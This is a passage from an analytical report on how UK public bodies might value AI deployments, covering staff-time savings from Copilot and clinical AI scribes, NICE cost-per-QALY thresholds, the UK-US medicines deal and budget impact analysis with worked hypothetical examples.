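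Schools could solve the problem by contributing between £500,000 and £600,000, which would leave both sides better off. In practice, the savings would be spread across many schools and councils, none of which could easily prove its share. Benger warned that data on such benefits are often sparse. He was also uneasy about counting patients' return to work, because it could favour people who are able to work.

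A central fund for AI would avoid this bargaining because its managers could count gains in every department. Before approving a project, they would still need to agree which savings departments will return to the fund and which they may keep. In the hearing example, if the schools kept their £600,000, the fund would have £1 million less for its next project.

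## Does staff time saved by AI count as a public benefit?

Deployment C, the cost-cutting project in the last example, ranked first only because the NHS could spend the £3 million it saved on patients. But most of the savings the British government expects from AI are hours of staff time, which officials convert into pounds at staff pay rates. Staff time also accounts for much of the £41 billion of benefits NHS England first claimed for its technology programme.

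The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which officials use alongside the Green Book to write business cases, sets out the method for valuing saved staff time. An analyst lists the jobs that an AI tool will affect, picks out the tasks it could do or speed up, estimates how long staff spend on them, and multiplies the time saved by average pay. If 50 caseworkers each save 100 hours a year at £20 an hour, the benefit is £100,000 a year.

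The framework puts the potential saving in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in cost reductions (5.3% of the salary bill) and £5.2 billion in productivity gains. It equates the productivity gains to 5.2 million working hours, which would make a civil servant's hour worth £1,000. The original analysis, in *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), gives 5.2 million hours a week. That is about 270 million hours a year, or roughly £19 an hour, which fits the average salary of £39,819 in their model.

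Ministers have a larger target of £45 billion a year from digital technology across the public sector. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reported that £36 billion of this would come from simplifying and automating services and that the government had not published its method.

### Where the £6.3 billion comes from

Ledingham and colleagues, most of whom work at the Government Digital Service (GDS), used a language model to split about 193,500 civil service job adverts into 1.5 million tasks. The model scored each task from 0 to 1 for its exposure to AI, and the researchers treated tasks that scored 0.7 or more as ones AI could take over. Because adverts rarely say how long a task takes, the researchers assumed that the first task listed takes the most time and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

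One advert, for a job processing visas, listed a salary of £38,680 and six tasks. The first two tasks scored above 0.7 and, on the assumption about order, filled 53% of the week, so the productivity gain was 53% of the salary, or £20,500. Where such tasks filled at least 80% of the week, Ledingham and colleagues assumed that the whole job could be eliminated and counted the full salary as a cost reduction. Scaling up to the full civil service, they estimated that this applied to about 34,000 jobs, and that staff in another 392,000 would keep their jobs and save part of their time.

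Nobody observed AI doing any of this work. The formula does not subtract the cost of software, training or checking, but it also leaves out pension and national insurance costs, which would raise the value of each hour. The result is useful for finding jobs where AI might help, but it is a poor forecast of government savings.

### What happens to the hour

Health economists count a nurse's hour as a cost because the nurse could have spent it on another patient. By the same reasoning, an hour that AI saves is worth whatever the nurse does with it. It improves net health benefit only if the hospital books fewer agency shifts, which lowers the extra cost of using AI, or if the nurse treats more patients or treats them better, which raises QALYs.

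Ledingham and colleagues acknowledge that a worker who saves half an hour a day and takes it as free time produces no productivity benefit, and that the gain is greatest when the time goes to the most valuable alternative use. But valuing every freed hour at full pay assumes that staff always use it for work worth at least their wages.

Officials call a saving "cashable" if it reduces spending or raises income. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, an article from Connected by Data, which campaigns on data governance, explains that the Treasury wanted investments in its spending review to produce cashable returns within three years. According to the article, many AI tools probably won't. A service with a backlog will use the time to clear it, and a policy team that can do research faster will probably be asked for more research. Cashable savings are more likely where demand is steady,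 as in answering calls or typing up paper forms. In one example from the benefits framework, Citizens Advice Scotland used an AI system to cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and moved advisers from its contact centre to the front line.

Small savings are especially hard to turn into cash. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, calculated that saving one minute on each of the government's 143 million complex transactions would free 1,200 person-years of work annually. Connected by Data estimated the pay for that work at about £29 million. But departments cannot cut 1,200 posts if the savings come one minute at a time across hundreds of services.

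Clearing a backlog saves little money but can help people a lot. The benefits framework calculates this benefit by multiplying the value of a day's access to a service by the number of days saved. If 10,000 people get a document five days sooner and each day is worth £2 to them, the benefit is £100,000. An analyst who counts that should not also count the staff hours that made it possible, because the hours and the shorter wait are the same benefit at different stages.

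Idle time can be useful too. According to Connected by Data, GPs reportedly told the government's AI team that they did not want software to reduce missed appointments, because they used the gaps to catch up, do paperwork and take a break.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known British figure is an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year, reported in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). From October to December 2024, 12 public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft's AI assistant, which drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files. A minister called the experiment's methodology "robust" in a statement to Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025).

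The 26 minutes is an average of users' own estimates of the time they saved. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey by choosing from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. It described no comparison group, so users had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without the software.

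The respondents may also have been keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. The benefits framework nevertheless converts the result into 1,130 people getting a full year back, a figure that matches 13 days for each of the 20,000. GDS was more careful, saying that the savings were self-reported and that it could not identify how staff had spent the time saved.

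The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, looked more closely at time savings. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analysed diaries in which 300 of the department's 1,000 licence holders recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department counted the time as lost if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was available.

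These corrections reduced the average saving only slightly for drafting documents, from 1.5 hours per task to 1.3. For data analysis it fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and for generating images a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of 0.5 hours. The second correction may be too large, since an extra task can be worth doing. But a survey that measured only time saved would miss this extra work.

The department also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18.5, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those working without it. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this, but the slide results are a reason to check the quality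 of work as well as its speed.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in those who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

### Trials of AI notetakers

The evidence is better for AI notetakers in medicine, because electronic records log how long doctors spend writing. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in Los Angeles to use one of two products or work as usual for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with Microsoft's DAX Copilot was 1.7%, which could be due to chance.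 Nabla saved 23 seconds per note and DAX Copilot saved 5, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

Doctors used the products in only about a third of visits, so regular users may save more time per note. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both products, although Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm this. Doctors also reported that significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

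A second randomised trial gave an AI notetaker to groups of clinicians at different times and compared those using it with those still waiting. The notetaker cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day without making the notes worse, and clinicians reported less exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

The larger studies from 2026 were not randomised. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes one in which Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a notetaker. Documentation time fell by 16 minutes a day more among adopters than among other clinicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that adopters also saw about half an extra patient a week.

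Those two results roughly show where the saved time goes. Sixteen minutes a day is 80 minutes over a five-day week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, doctors spent only about 10 of those 80 minutes seeing more patients. They may have spent the rest on longer conversations, which could help patients, or finished work earlier, which could keep them in the job. A business case that priced all 80 minutes as extra visits would overstate the value of those visits by a factor of eight.

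Income is an even less reliable measure of public benefit. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who adopted AI notetakers billed for 5.8% more work, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. The hospital gains that money, but an insurer or the taxpayer pays it. The public benefits only if patients receive more or better care in return.

Doctors who don't use digital scribes may get faster too. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient among users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. So users would probably have saved 0.3 of the 0.5 minutes without the software.

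### From minutes to pounds

Suppose Copilot really saves a civil servant 26 minutes a day. Over a year, that adds up to 13 working days of 7.4 hours, or about 96 hours. At £20.70 an hour (the average salary divided by paid hours), that time is worth £1,990. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that a licence has a list price of £277 a year. The table shows the net value per person if staff put all, half or none of the saved time into work worth its cost in wages. The last column repeats the calculation for a saving of 10 minutes a day, in case users overestimated the time they saved.

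| Saved time that staff use well | Net value at 26 minutes a day | Net value at 10 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | £1,710 | £490 |
| Half | £720 | £110 |
| None | −£280 | −£280 |

For 20,000 people, the top and bottom of the middle column differ by about £40 million a year, and the Copilot survey cannot show where in that range the true value falls.

The Copilot licence pays for itself if staff make good use of about a seventh of the time it is claimed to save, or just under four minutes a day. That makes it a reasonable purchase on fairly pessimistic assumptions, provided that training is cheap and few mistakes get through. The time spent checking its output should count too. It would if officials assessed the person and the software together, as Hill and colleagues recommended to NICE. But to rank AI deployments, a government needs to know how large each benefit is. Copilot's could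 be anything from a small loss to £1,710 a person, so it could rank almost anywhere.

### Time as an early sign

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, asks for much stronger evidence than the benefits framework does. Evaluators start with a "theory of change", an account of each step from introducing the software to its final effects, including possible harms. They measure how the service performs beforehand and choose a comparison group, considering a randomised trial first. Such trials are fairly easy to run with software, because officials can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Evaluators should also check whether effects differ between groups of people, and repeat the evaluation as the product changes.

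The guidance includes an invented trial in which some civil servants write ministerial briefings with a language model and others write them without one. A briefing takes 3 hours 15 minutes with the model and 4 hours 55 minutes without it. Expert reviewers give the two sets almost identical scores, which rules out worse work as the source of the time saving. But people in both groups write about five briefings each, so those using the model finish with more than eight spare hours each and no extra briefings. The example does not cover how they use those hours. Its evaluators extrapolate the saving to the whole civil service only as an initial indication, and warn that it may not hold at that scale.

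Used like this, time savings are a sensible early measure. They appear within weeks, whereas a shorter waiting list may take a year and depends on many other things. If a hospital buys a notetaker to free up appointments but doctors spend as long on their notes as before, the hospital can stop or change the project without waiting to see whether it treats more patients.

Time saved is a worse measure of an AI system's value when the system helps in other ways. DAX Copilot saved almost no time in Los Angeles, but doctors who had it reported less exhaustion, and a hospital that struggles to keep its doctors might value that more than saving 23 seconds a note. So a hospital should decide before it buys a system whether it wants doctors to see more patients, leave on time or write better notes. Evaluators would then know what to measure, and the finance department would know whether to expect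 any money back.

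## Where would a spending threshold for AI come from?

The £277 a department pays for a Copilot licence could have bought something else. A threshold puts a value on that alternative, so officials don't have to search for it before every purchase. But economists use "threshold" for two different figures.

A spending threshold could be based on what a budget already buys at the margin, meaning the benefit that would be lost if a service's budget fell by £1 million, or gained if it rose by £1 million. It could also be based on what society is willing to pay for the benefit. For a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the health department's figure for the first is £15,000 and the Treasury's figure for the second is £70,000.

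Both figures could be correct. That would be an argument for a bigger NHS budget, since the NHS could produce a QALY for £15,000 that people value at £70,000. It would not justify paying £40,000 per QALY out of the existing budget, because the same money would have produced 2.7 QALYs in other care. As long as the budget is fixed, the threshold should be based on the £15,000 figure.

NICE's original range came from neither. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE had no explicit threshold when it began in 1999. In 2004 it adopted £20,000 to £30,000, which reflected what its committees had tended to accept.

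### What the NHS pays for a QALY

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the … cost-effectiveness threshold*, tried to measure how much health existing NHS spending produces. The 152 local bodies that controlled nearly all NHS spending in England in 2008 divided it differently between 23 programmes, such as cancer and mental health. If areas that spend more on cancer have fewer cancer deaths, the difference gives some idea of what the extra money achieves.

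A simple comparison would mislead, because areas with more illness receive more money and also have more deaths. The researchers therefore looked for differences in spending that did not result from local health. They used social and economic facts from the census that helped to predict an area's spending but, they assumed, affected deaths only through that spending. They then worked in four steps:

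1. They estimated how far an extra 1% of spending on a programme reduced the years of life lost to early death. Only 11 of the 23 programmes had suitable death records.
2. They converted this into QALYs, assuming that money reduces illness among the living by the same percentage as it reduces early death.
3. They applied an average of these effects to most of the programmes without death records.
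4. They added up the QALYs from a 1% rise in the whole NHS budget and divided the cost by the total.

An extra £35 million spent on cancer produced 2,064 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), at about £17,000 each. Across the NHS, the cost per QALY was £12,936. Claxton and colleagues estimated an 89% probability that the true NHS-wide figure was below £20,000, and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000.

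### The disputed steps

Those probabilities account only for the statistical error in the first step. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) shows that different assumptions in the other steps can change the result substantially.

The NHS does not routinely record patients' quality of life, so the second step is largely a guess. In a later estimate by the same method, an extra £10 million produced 694 QALYs, 500 of them from unmeasured improvements in quality of life. If the NHS is only half as good at improving quality of life as at prolonging life, the cost of a QALY in that estimate rises to £22,497.

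Claxton and colleagues also assumed that someone whose death the NHS prevents then faces the same risk of dying as other people of that age, so each prevented death adds 4.5 years of life on average. If it adds two years instead, their figure becomes £29,314. They also scaled up their results because their separate models for each programme did not account for all of a change in spending. Without that adjustment, the figure is £18,317.

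OHE summarises an older objection that differences between areas in one year may not show what happens when one area's budget changes. Claxton and colleagues think £12,936 is probably too high, partly because treatment in one year can prevent deaths in later years.

The choice of threshold determines whether the invented product, which gives 0.25 QALYs per patient for an extra £6,000 (an ICER of £24,000), produces a net health gain or loss. At a threshold of £25,000, its net health benefit is 0.01 QALYs per patient. At £15,000, it is minus 0.15, because £6,000 would have produced 0.4 QALYs in other care. For 10,000 patients, the result changes from a gain of 100 QALYs to a loss of 1,500.

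| Basis of the estimate | Cost of an NHS QALY | Net health benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claxton and colleagues' central figure | £12,936 | −0.21 |
| Health department's working figure | £15,000 | −0.15 |
| No scaling up of programme spending | £18,317 | −0.08 |
| NHS half as good at improving life as prolonging it | £22,497 | −0.02 |
| Two extra years per death prevented | £29,314 | +0.05 |

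These estimates are in prices from 2008 to 2016. Adjusting the £15,000 for inflation gives about £19,000 at the end of 2024, and the product would still do slightly more harm than good. But Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) explain in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that inflation is a poor guide to the threshold. The threshold measures how productive the NHS is, and productivity can rise or fall while prices rise.

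Several studies have estimated a figure of about £13,000 or less, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues are impressed by the agreement. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a core group of researchers produced most of those studies and reused the same assumptions about quality of life. The true figure is probably below NICE's range, but nobody can say by how much.

### Twenty years of new drugs

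In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used the £15,000 figure to check NICE's record. They took the cost and QALY gain of 183 new drugs from NICE's appraisals between 2000 and 2020 and estimated the number of patients from sales data.

The drugs gave patients 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. Other NHS care would have produced 5.00 million QALYs for that money, at £15,000 per QALY, so the net loss was 1.25 million. Cancer drugs alone accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million. Drugs for infections were among the groups that produced more health than they displaced.

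The new drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so Naci and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the NHS could have produced a QALY for less. When they assumed the NHS would have needed £30,000 to produce one, the drugs produced more health than other NHS care would have for the same money.

Jordan replied for the industry's trade body, the ABPI, in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* She argues that nobody knows the real opportunity cost and that the NHS does not usually close services to pay for a drug. She adds that many routine services, including maternity care, would fail a strict cost-effectiveness test, and that drug companies returned £6.5 billion in rebates between 2019 and 2023.

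Jordan is right that the £15,000 figure is uncertain, but her other objections are weaker. A rising drugs bill can harm patients even if no services close, because hospitals may leave posts empty or let waiting lists grow. Claxton and colleagues' estimate is an average across NHS programmes, so it already includes services that produce few QALYs for the money. Subtracting all £6.5 billion in rebates, most of it from after the study period, would still leave a net loss of about 0.8 million QALYs.

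### A threshold set in a trade deal

On 1 December 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement on medicines. The United States would charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. In return, Britain would raise both ends of NICE's range by £5,000, take smaller rebates from drug companies and increase spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to 0.6% by 2036.

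Previously, only NICE's board could change the threshold. The health secretary can now set it for technology appraisals and for the programme on very rare diseases, and NICE no longer has to consult on the resulting changes. Ministers still cannot tell NICE what to conclude about a particular product. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76% of the 203 people and organisations who responded opposed dropping the consultation. The department replied that an elected government should decide what share of the health budget goes to new treatments.

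The department's impact assessment of the new power did not estimate its effect on health, because any effect would come from using the power, not from having it. Economists outside government have since tried to estimate the effect. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra £1 billion a year spent on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That implies a cost of only about £8,300 per QALY. At £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs.

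The best-known figure is larger. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill calculated in July 2026 that the deal would cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this calculation counts the care the NHS would lose but not the health patients would gain from the medicines. It also applies the method to recent pay rises for resident doctors, gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, and argues from this that the method can make any large spending commitment look like a disaster.

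The objection about missing benefits is fair, because the rise has already helped some patients. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) reports that women can now receive Enhertu, a breast cancer drug that NICE had earlier rejected. But even if every extra pound bought new health at £35,000 per QALY, the gain would be only 43% of what the same money would have produced at £15,000. Some of the money will also go on higher prices for drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. The comparison with doctors' pay is less persuasive, because pay rises use money that could have treated patients, whatever the merits of the settlement.

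A higher threshold for AI would likewise let suppliers charge more for the same software. A tool that adds 0.01 QALYs per patient, with no other effect on costs, is worth at most £150 per patient at a threshold of £15,000 per QALY and £350 at £35,000.

NICE was still waiting for the government to decide whether the new range should also cover its HealthTech programme, where most AI products go. Until then, an AI tool at £24,000 per QALY would fall below the new range in a technology appraisal but in the middle of the old range in the HealthTech programme, so a committee there would look harder at the evidence.

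OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* suggests that ministers should control the threshold, since it ought to reflect aims such as economic growth as well as health, but says they should explain what evidence they used. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues fear that cost-effectiveness analysis will be done only for show if trade negotiators choose the threshold. A government could meet both concerns by publishing analysts' estimate of what the money spent on AI would otherwise achieve, along with how much extra ministers have decided to pay. Naci and colleagues suggest reporting each decision as QALYs lost per QALY gained. If an AI tool were approved at £30,000 per QALY when other care costs £15,000 per QALY, two QALYs would be lost for each one gained.

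### There is no single AI budget

A hospital might pay for an AI tool from its own budget, with money from NHS England's technology programme or with a grant from a central fund. Spending from each source displaces something different, so each source needs a different threshold.

Even within health, the threshold would depend on which budget the money comes from. A commentary published by Bangor University (2026) cites research from York suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing illness would produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. That works out at roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and about £15,000 for treatment. An AI tool that costs £10,000 per QALY would then be a good use of a treatment budget but a poor use of a prevention budget.

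Public services outside health have much less evidence for setting a threshold. Even NICE worked for more than a decade without an estimate of what its threshold should be, and the NHS appears to be unusual in having even a disputed one. Without an estimate, it is easy to approve the wrong projects. Suppose an extra £1 million produces £2 million of benefit in the courts and £4 million in schools. A £1 million court tool that produces £3 million of benefit is worth buying from the courts' budget, but a central fund that could spend the same money on schools should reject it. A single national threshold of £3 of benefit per £1 would be too strict for the courts and too lenient for schools.

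A dedicated AI fund could find its own threshold without any statistics, as long as the bids arrive together and use the same unit. In this hypothetical example, the fund has £10 million to spend.

| Bid | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per £1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3 million | £15 million | £5.00 | Fund |
| B | £4 million | £16 million | £4.00 | Fund |
| C | £3 million | £9 million | £3.00 | Fund |
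| D | £3 million | £7.5 million | £2.50 | Refuse |

Bid D would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its benefits are more than twice its costs. But funding it would mean dropping C, which would lose £1.5 million of benefit. The threshold for this fund is therefore £3 of benefit per £1 spent, and a later bid of a similar size has to beat that. NICE lacks the information to do this for the whole NHS, but a fund with 30 bids needs only 30 estimates. However, departments would soon learn the threshold and have a reason to forecast benefits just above it.

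### Systems that save money

Cost per QALY works well when a product costs more and does more good, as most drugs do. Of the 339 drug uses that Naci and colleagues studied, only 40 saved money, and they left those out of their charts of ICERs. Savings were more common in the two largest reviews of medical AI, where more than half the products saved money.

The ratio then stops being useful, as three invented tools show.

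| Tool | Change in cost per patient | Change in QALYs | ICER | Net health benefit at £15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −£150 | +0.01 | −£15,000 | +0.02 |
| B | −£150 | +0.05 | −£3,000 | +0.06 |
| C | +£150 | −0.01 | −£15,000 | −0.02 |

Tools A and C have the same ICER, although A saves money and improves health while C costs money and worsens health. B is the best of the three, but ranking them from lowest to highest ICER would put it last, whereas ranking them by net health benefit gives the right order.

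The threshold has the opposite effect when a tool saves money but leaves patients in somewhat worse health. If replacing a nurse's phone call with a chatbot loses 0.05 QALYs per patient, the chatbot has to save at least £750 per patient to be worthwhile at £15,000 per QALY, and £1,750 at £35,000. A low threshold therefore makes it harder to approve AI that costs extra, and easier to approve AI that replaces staff and does the job slightly worse. An official who picked a low figure to be cautious with public money could end up approving more of these replacements.

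Claxton and colleagues also found that changes in spending affected health more in areas under financial pressure, which were more likely to be cutting services than expanding them. Taking money from a struggling hospital may therefore do more harm than giving the same amount to a financially secure one would do good.

That could matter for AI because one organisation often pays while another saves. A tool might cost GP practices £1 million and save hospitals £1.2 million. If practices lose a QALY for every £12,000 they give up, and hospitals gain one for every £18,000 they receive, patients lose about 83 QALYs and gain about 67. The tool saves £200,000 overall but leaves patients less healthy, unless hospitals compensate the practices.

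### When money isn't what runs out

A hospital may have the cash for five AI tools but only one team that can connect them to its patient records. The team's time is then the limit, and the hospital should rank tools by QALYs gained per week of that time. A tool that gains 40 QALYs and takes ten weeks to install is better than one that gains 60 and takes thirty, because in thirty weeks the team could install three tools like the first and gain 120 QALYs.

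Most tools use both money and scarce time, so the calculation needs a threshold for each:

Net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ cost of a QALY elsewhere) − (weeks used × QALYs per week elsewhere)

Suppose a tool gains 50 QALYs, costs £300,000 excluding the team's pay, and needs 20 weeks of the team's time. At £15,000 per QALY, the money would have produced 20 QALYs elsewhere, so the net gain is 30. But if the team's next best project gains two QALYs a week, that project would gain 40 QALYs in the same 20 weeks. The tool then has a net loss of 10 QALYs, and the hospital should install something else.

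The same formula works for computing capacity, with processor-hours in place of weeks. It is needed only where capacity has a hard limit, such as when a public supercomputer is fully booked or the data cannot leave a secure machine. If a department can rent more processors, the rental is part of the ordinary monetary cost.

Scanners and specialists can be the bottleneck too. NICE's committee on chest X-ray software worried that false alarms would overload CT services. An analyst who counted only the average price of each unnecessary scan would understate the harm if it also delayed a scan for someone with cancer.

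### The data a department would need

A department would need several kinds of records to copy the NHS method. The last column lists records that a court service might use.

| What the method needs | What the NHS researchers used | Possible equivalent for courts |
|---|---|---|
| Many local units | 152 local health bodies | Local court areas |
| Spending by purpose | 23 programmes | Criminal, family and civil cases |
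| A result measured everywhere | Years of life lost, in 11 programmes | Waiting times and successful appeals |
| A measure of need | Local levels of illness | Number and difficulty of cases |
| Spending differences unrelated to need | Predictions from census data | Quirks in the funding formula |
| A common unit | QALYs | The value of a shorter wait or a correct verdict |

The last row would be the hardest to fill. Courts record how long people wait, but wrong verdicts are harder to count. A successful appeal is only a rough sign that the first verdict was wrong, and many wrong verdicts never reach an appeal. A threshold based on waiting times alone would favour AI that makes courts faster over AI that makes them more accurate.

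Small samples are another obstacle. Even 152 areas were too few for the NHS researchers to estimate all their programmes in one model. England and Wales have only 43 territorial police forces, so a similar estimate for policing would be very imprecise. Schools are more promising, because there are thousands of them and pupils sit national exams.

A department with poor records could run an experiment instead. It could give extra money to randomly chosen courts or job centres, with no conditions on how they spend it, and compare their results with those of the others after two or three years. This would measure what a marginal pound buys without the assumptions about census data. The Treasury might dislike handing out money by lottery, but a fund with more good applicants than it can afford could choose among them at random at little extra cost.

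In the meantime, officials can test whether the choice of threshold would change a decision. For fracture software at £1 per scan, lowering the threshold from £20,000 per QALY to Claxton and colleagues' £12,936 raises the health gain needed per scan from about 26 minutes in full health to about 41. The result would probably be the same at both thresholds. The threshold matters much more for expensive systems with modest benefits and for systems that save money by doing a job slightly worse, so a department should first estimate its threshold in the areas where it plans to buy such systems.

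## What would budget impact analysis show about AI?

A product can be good value at any plausible threshold and still cost more than a health service has to spend this year. Payers can use budget impact analysis to spot this in advance. Analysts forecast how much the payer's total spending will change in each of the next few years, given how many people will use the product. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, by contrast, they usually model an average patient's lifetime and count health as well as money.

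The same product can look different in the two analyses. If a treatment costs £10,000 per patient now and prevents £30,000 of hospital care twenty years later, a cost-effectiveness analysis shows a saving, because the £30,000 is worth about £15,000 after discounting. A three-year budget impact analysis shows only the £10,000 cost.

### From users to a yearly bill

Analysts build the forecast in six steps:

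1. They count the people who could use the product.
2. They estimate the share who will use it each year, known as uptake.
3. They multiply the number of users by the yearly cost of each, which includes the price and running costs such as monitoring.
4. They add set-up costs, such as training.
5. They add the cost of any extra work the product creates elsewhere.
6. They subtract spending that stops because of the product (the "offsets").

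Budget impact in a year = (eligible users × uptake × yearly cost per user) + set-up costs + cost of extra work − spending avoided

Analysts don't normally discount the result, because the payer owes the full bill when it arrives. For the same reason, they count a saving as an offset only if the payer stops spending the money.

In England, NICE makes this forecast for new medicines. Under NHS England's *NHS commercial framework for new medicines*, a net cost above £40 million in any of the first three years leads to price talks with the company. The forecast does not affect NICE's judgement of cost-effectiveness, as NHS England explained when it consulted on the test in 2024.

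The trigger was £20 million when the test began in 2017. NHS England's *Budget Impact Test threshold consultation* reports that 36 of 45 respondents supported an increase, though more than half of the 45 came from the pharmaceutical industry. Some opponents said a higher trigger would increase spending on medicines. NHS England doubled the trigger to £40 million, and this is due to last until the current pricing agreement with the industry expires. *Testing a new approach to the Budget Impact Test* (Turner, 2026) still used £40 million in late November.

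### Good value, but too expensive

The NHS had trouble paying for a cost-effective drug before the test existed. Sofosbuvir, combined with other drugs, cured up to 90% of hepatitis C patients. NICE judged it cost-effective because it spared the NHS years of expensive care. But *Hepatitis C drug delayed by NHS due to high cost* (Boseley, 2015) reports that NHS England expected a bill of £1 billion for every 20,000 patients. Some people close to the discussions told HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that they doubted the total would be so high.

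At NHS England's request, NICE extended the deadline for funding the drug to the end of July 2015. Rationing of hepatitis C drugs continued after that. Medical Xpress (2016), summarising an investigation by The BMJ, reported that some patients had faced several delays and were buying the drugs themselves through overseas "buyers' clubs". NHS England blamed Gilead's price, but the rules at the time did not allow it to negotiate its own deal with a drug company. The budget impact test later gave it an opportunity to do so.

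Tirzepatide, an obesity drug sold as Mounjaro, was a larger problem because so many people qualified for it. NHS England's *Submission Template*, a formal request to NICE for more time, calculated the effect if all 2.8 million eligible patients came forward in the first year and 70% started treatment. The drug alone would cost £2.9 billion in its second year, equal to 28% of the budget for medicines in primary care. Starting and managing treatment would take 18% of all GP appointments and require more dietitians than the NHS employed.

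This was closer to a worst case than a forecast, since it is unlikely that every eligible patient would ask for the drug within a year. But even a third of that demand would have cost nearly £1 billion a year. NICE estimated that 3.4 million people were eligible. It gave the NHS up to 12 years to offer the drug to all of them and expected about 220,000 to get it in the first three. NICE will review the timetable within those three years, using evidence from the early patients.

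GPs began the Mounjaro rollout with the patients in greatest need, who had a body mass index of at least 40 and at least four related conditions, such as type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. NHS England gave local health bodies a fixed sum for 2025/26 regardless of how many patients were treated, so they had to cover any overspend. A committee of MPs called the rollout "unambitious" and said the delay would force many people to pay privately, according to Hits Radio's *MPs criticise NHS rollout of weight-loss drug Mounjaro*.

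### An AI assistant for 120,000 clinicians

A hypothetical AI assistant drafts clinical notes and points out illnesses a doctor may have missed. A licence costs £1,000 a year. Of 200,000 eligible clinicians, 20% use it in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third.

Each new user costs £250 to train and connect, and monitoring costs £100 per user per year. Because the assistant suggests more possible illnesses, each user orders five extra tests a year at £60 each. The supplier says the assistant saves each clinician 50 hours a year, worth £2,000 in pay.

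| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Licences | £40m | £80m | £120m |
| Training and connection | £10m | £10m | £10m |
| Monitoring | £4m | £8m | £12m |
| Extra tests | £12m | £24m | £36m |
| **Budget impact if time saved releases no cash** | **£66m** | **£122m** | **£178m** |
| Budget impact if all the time saved becomes cash | −£14m | −£38m | −£62m |

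The supplier could say the assistant would save £114 million over three years, while the finance director might have to find £366 million. In the third year, the assistant would pay for itself only if nearly three-quarters of the time saved were turned into cash savings, which seems very unlikely. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, warns that experience in government and business has not yet borne out promises of large financial savings from AI.

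The assistant could still be worth buying. If its use added 0.15 QALYs a year for each clinician, spread across all their patients, the NHS would gain 18,000 QALYs in the third year at about £9,900 each, less than the £15,000 the health department thinks the NHS pays for a QALY elsewhere. But the NHS would have to find £178 million that year.

In the first year, the full cost would exceed NICE's £40 million trigger, but the licence fee alone would not. Counting only licences would therefore mean missing the first chance to negotiate.

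### More detection, more demand

Hill and colleagues compare the extra tests that result from AI to those that follow a new screening programme. Earlier detection leads to more referrals and sometimes years of check-ups, so the NHS pays now for benefits that may arrive much later. A model in which AI only replaces existing work leaves out these costs.

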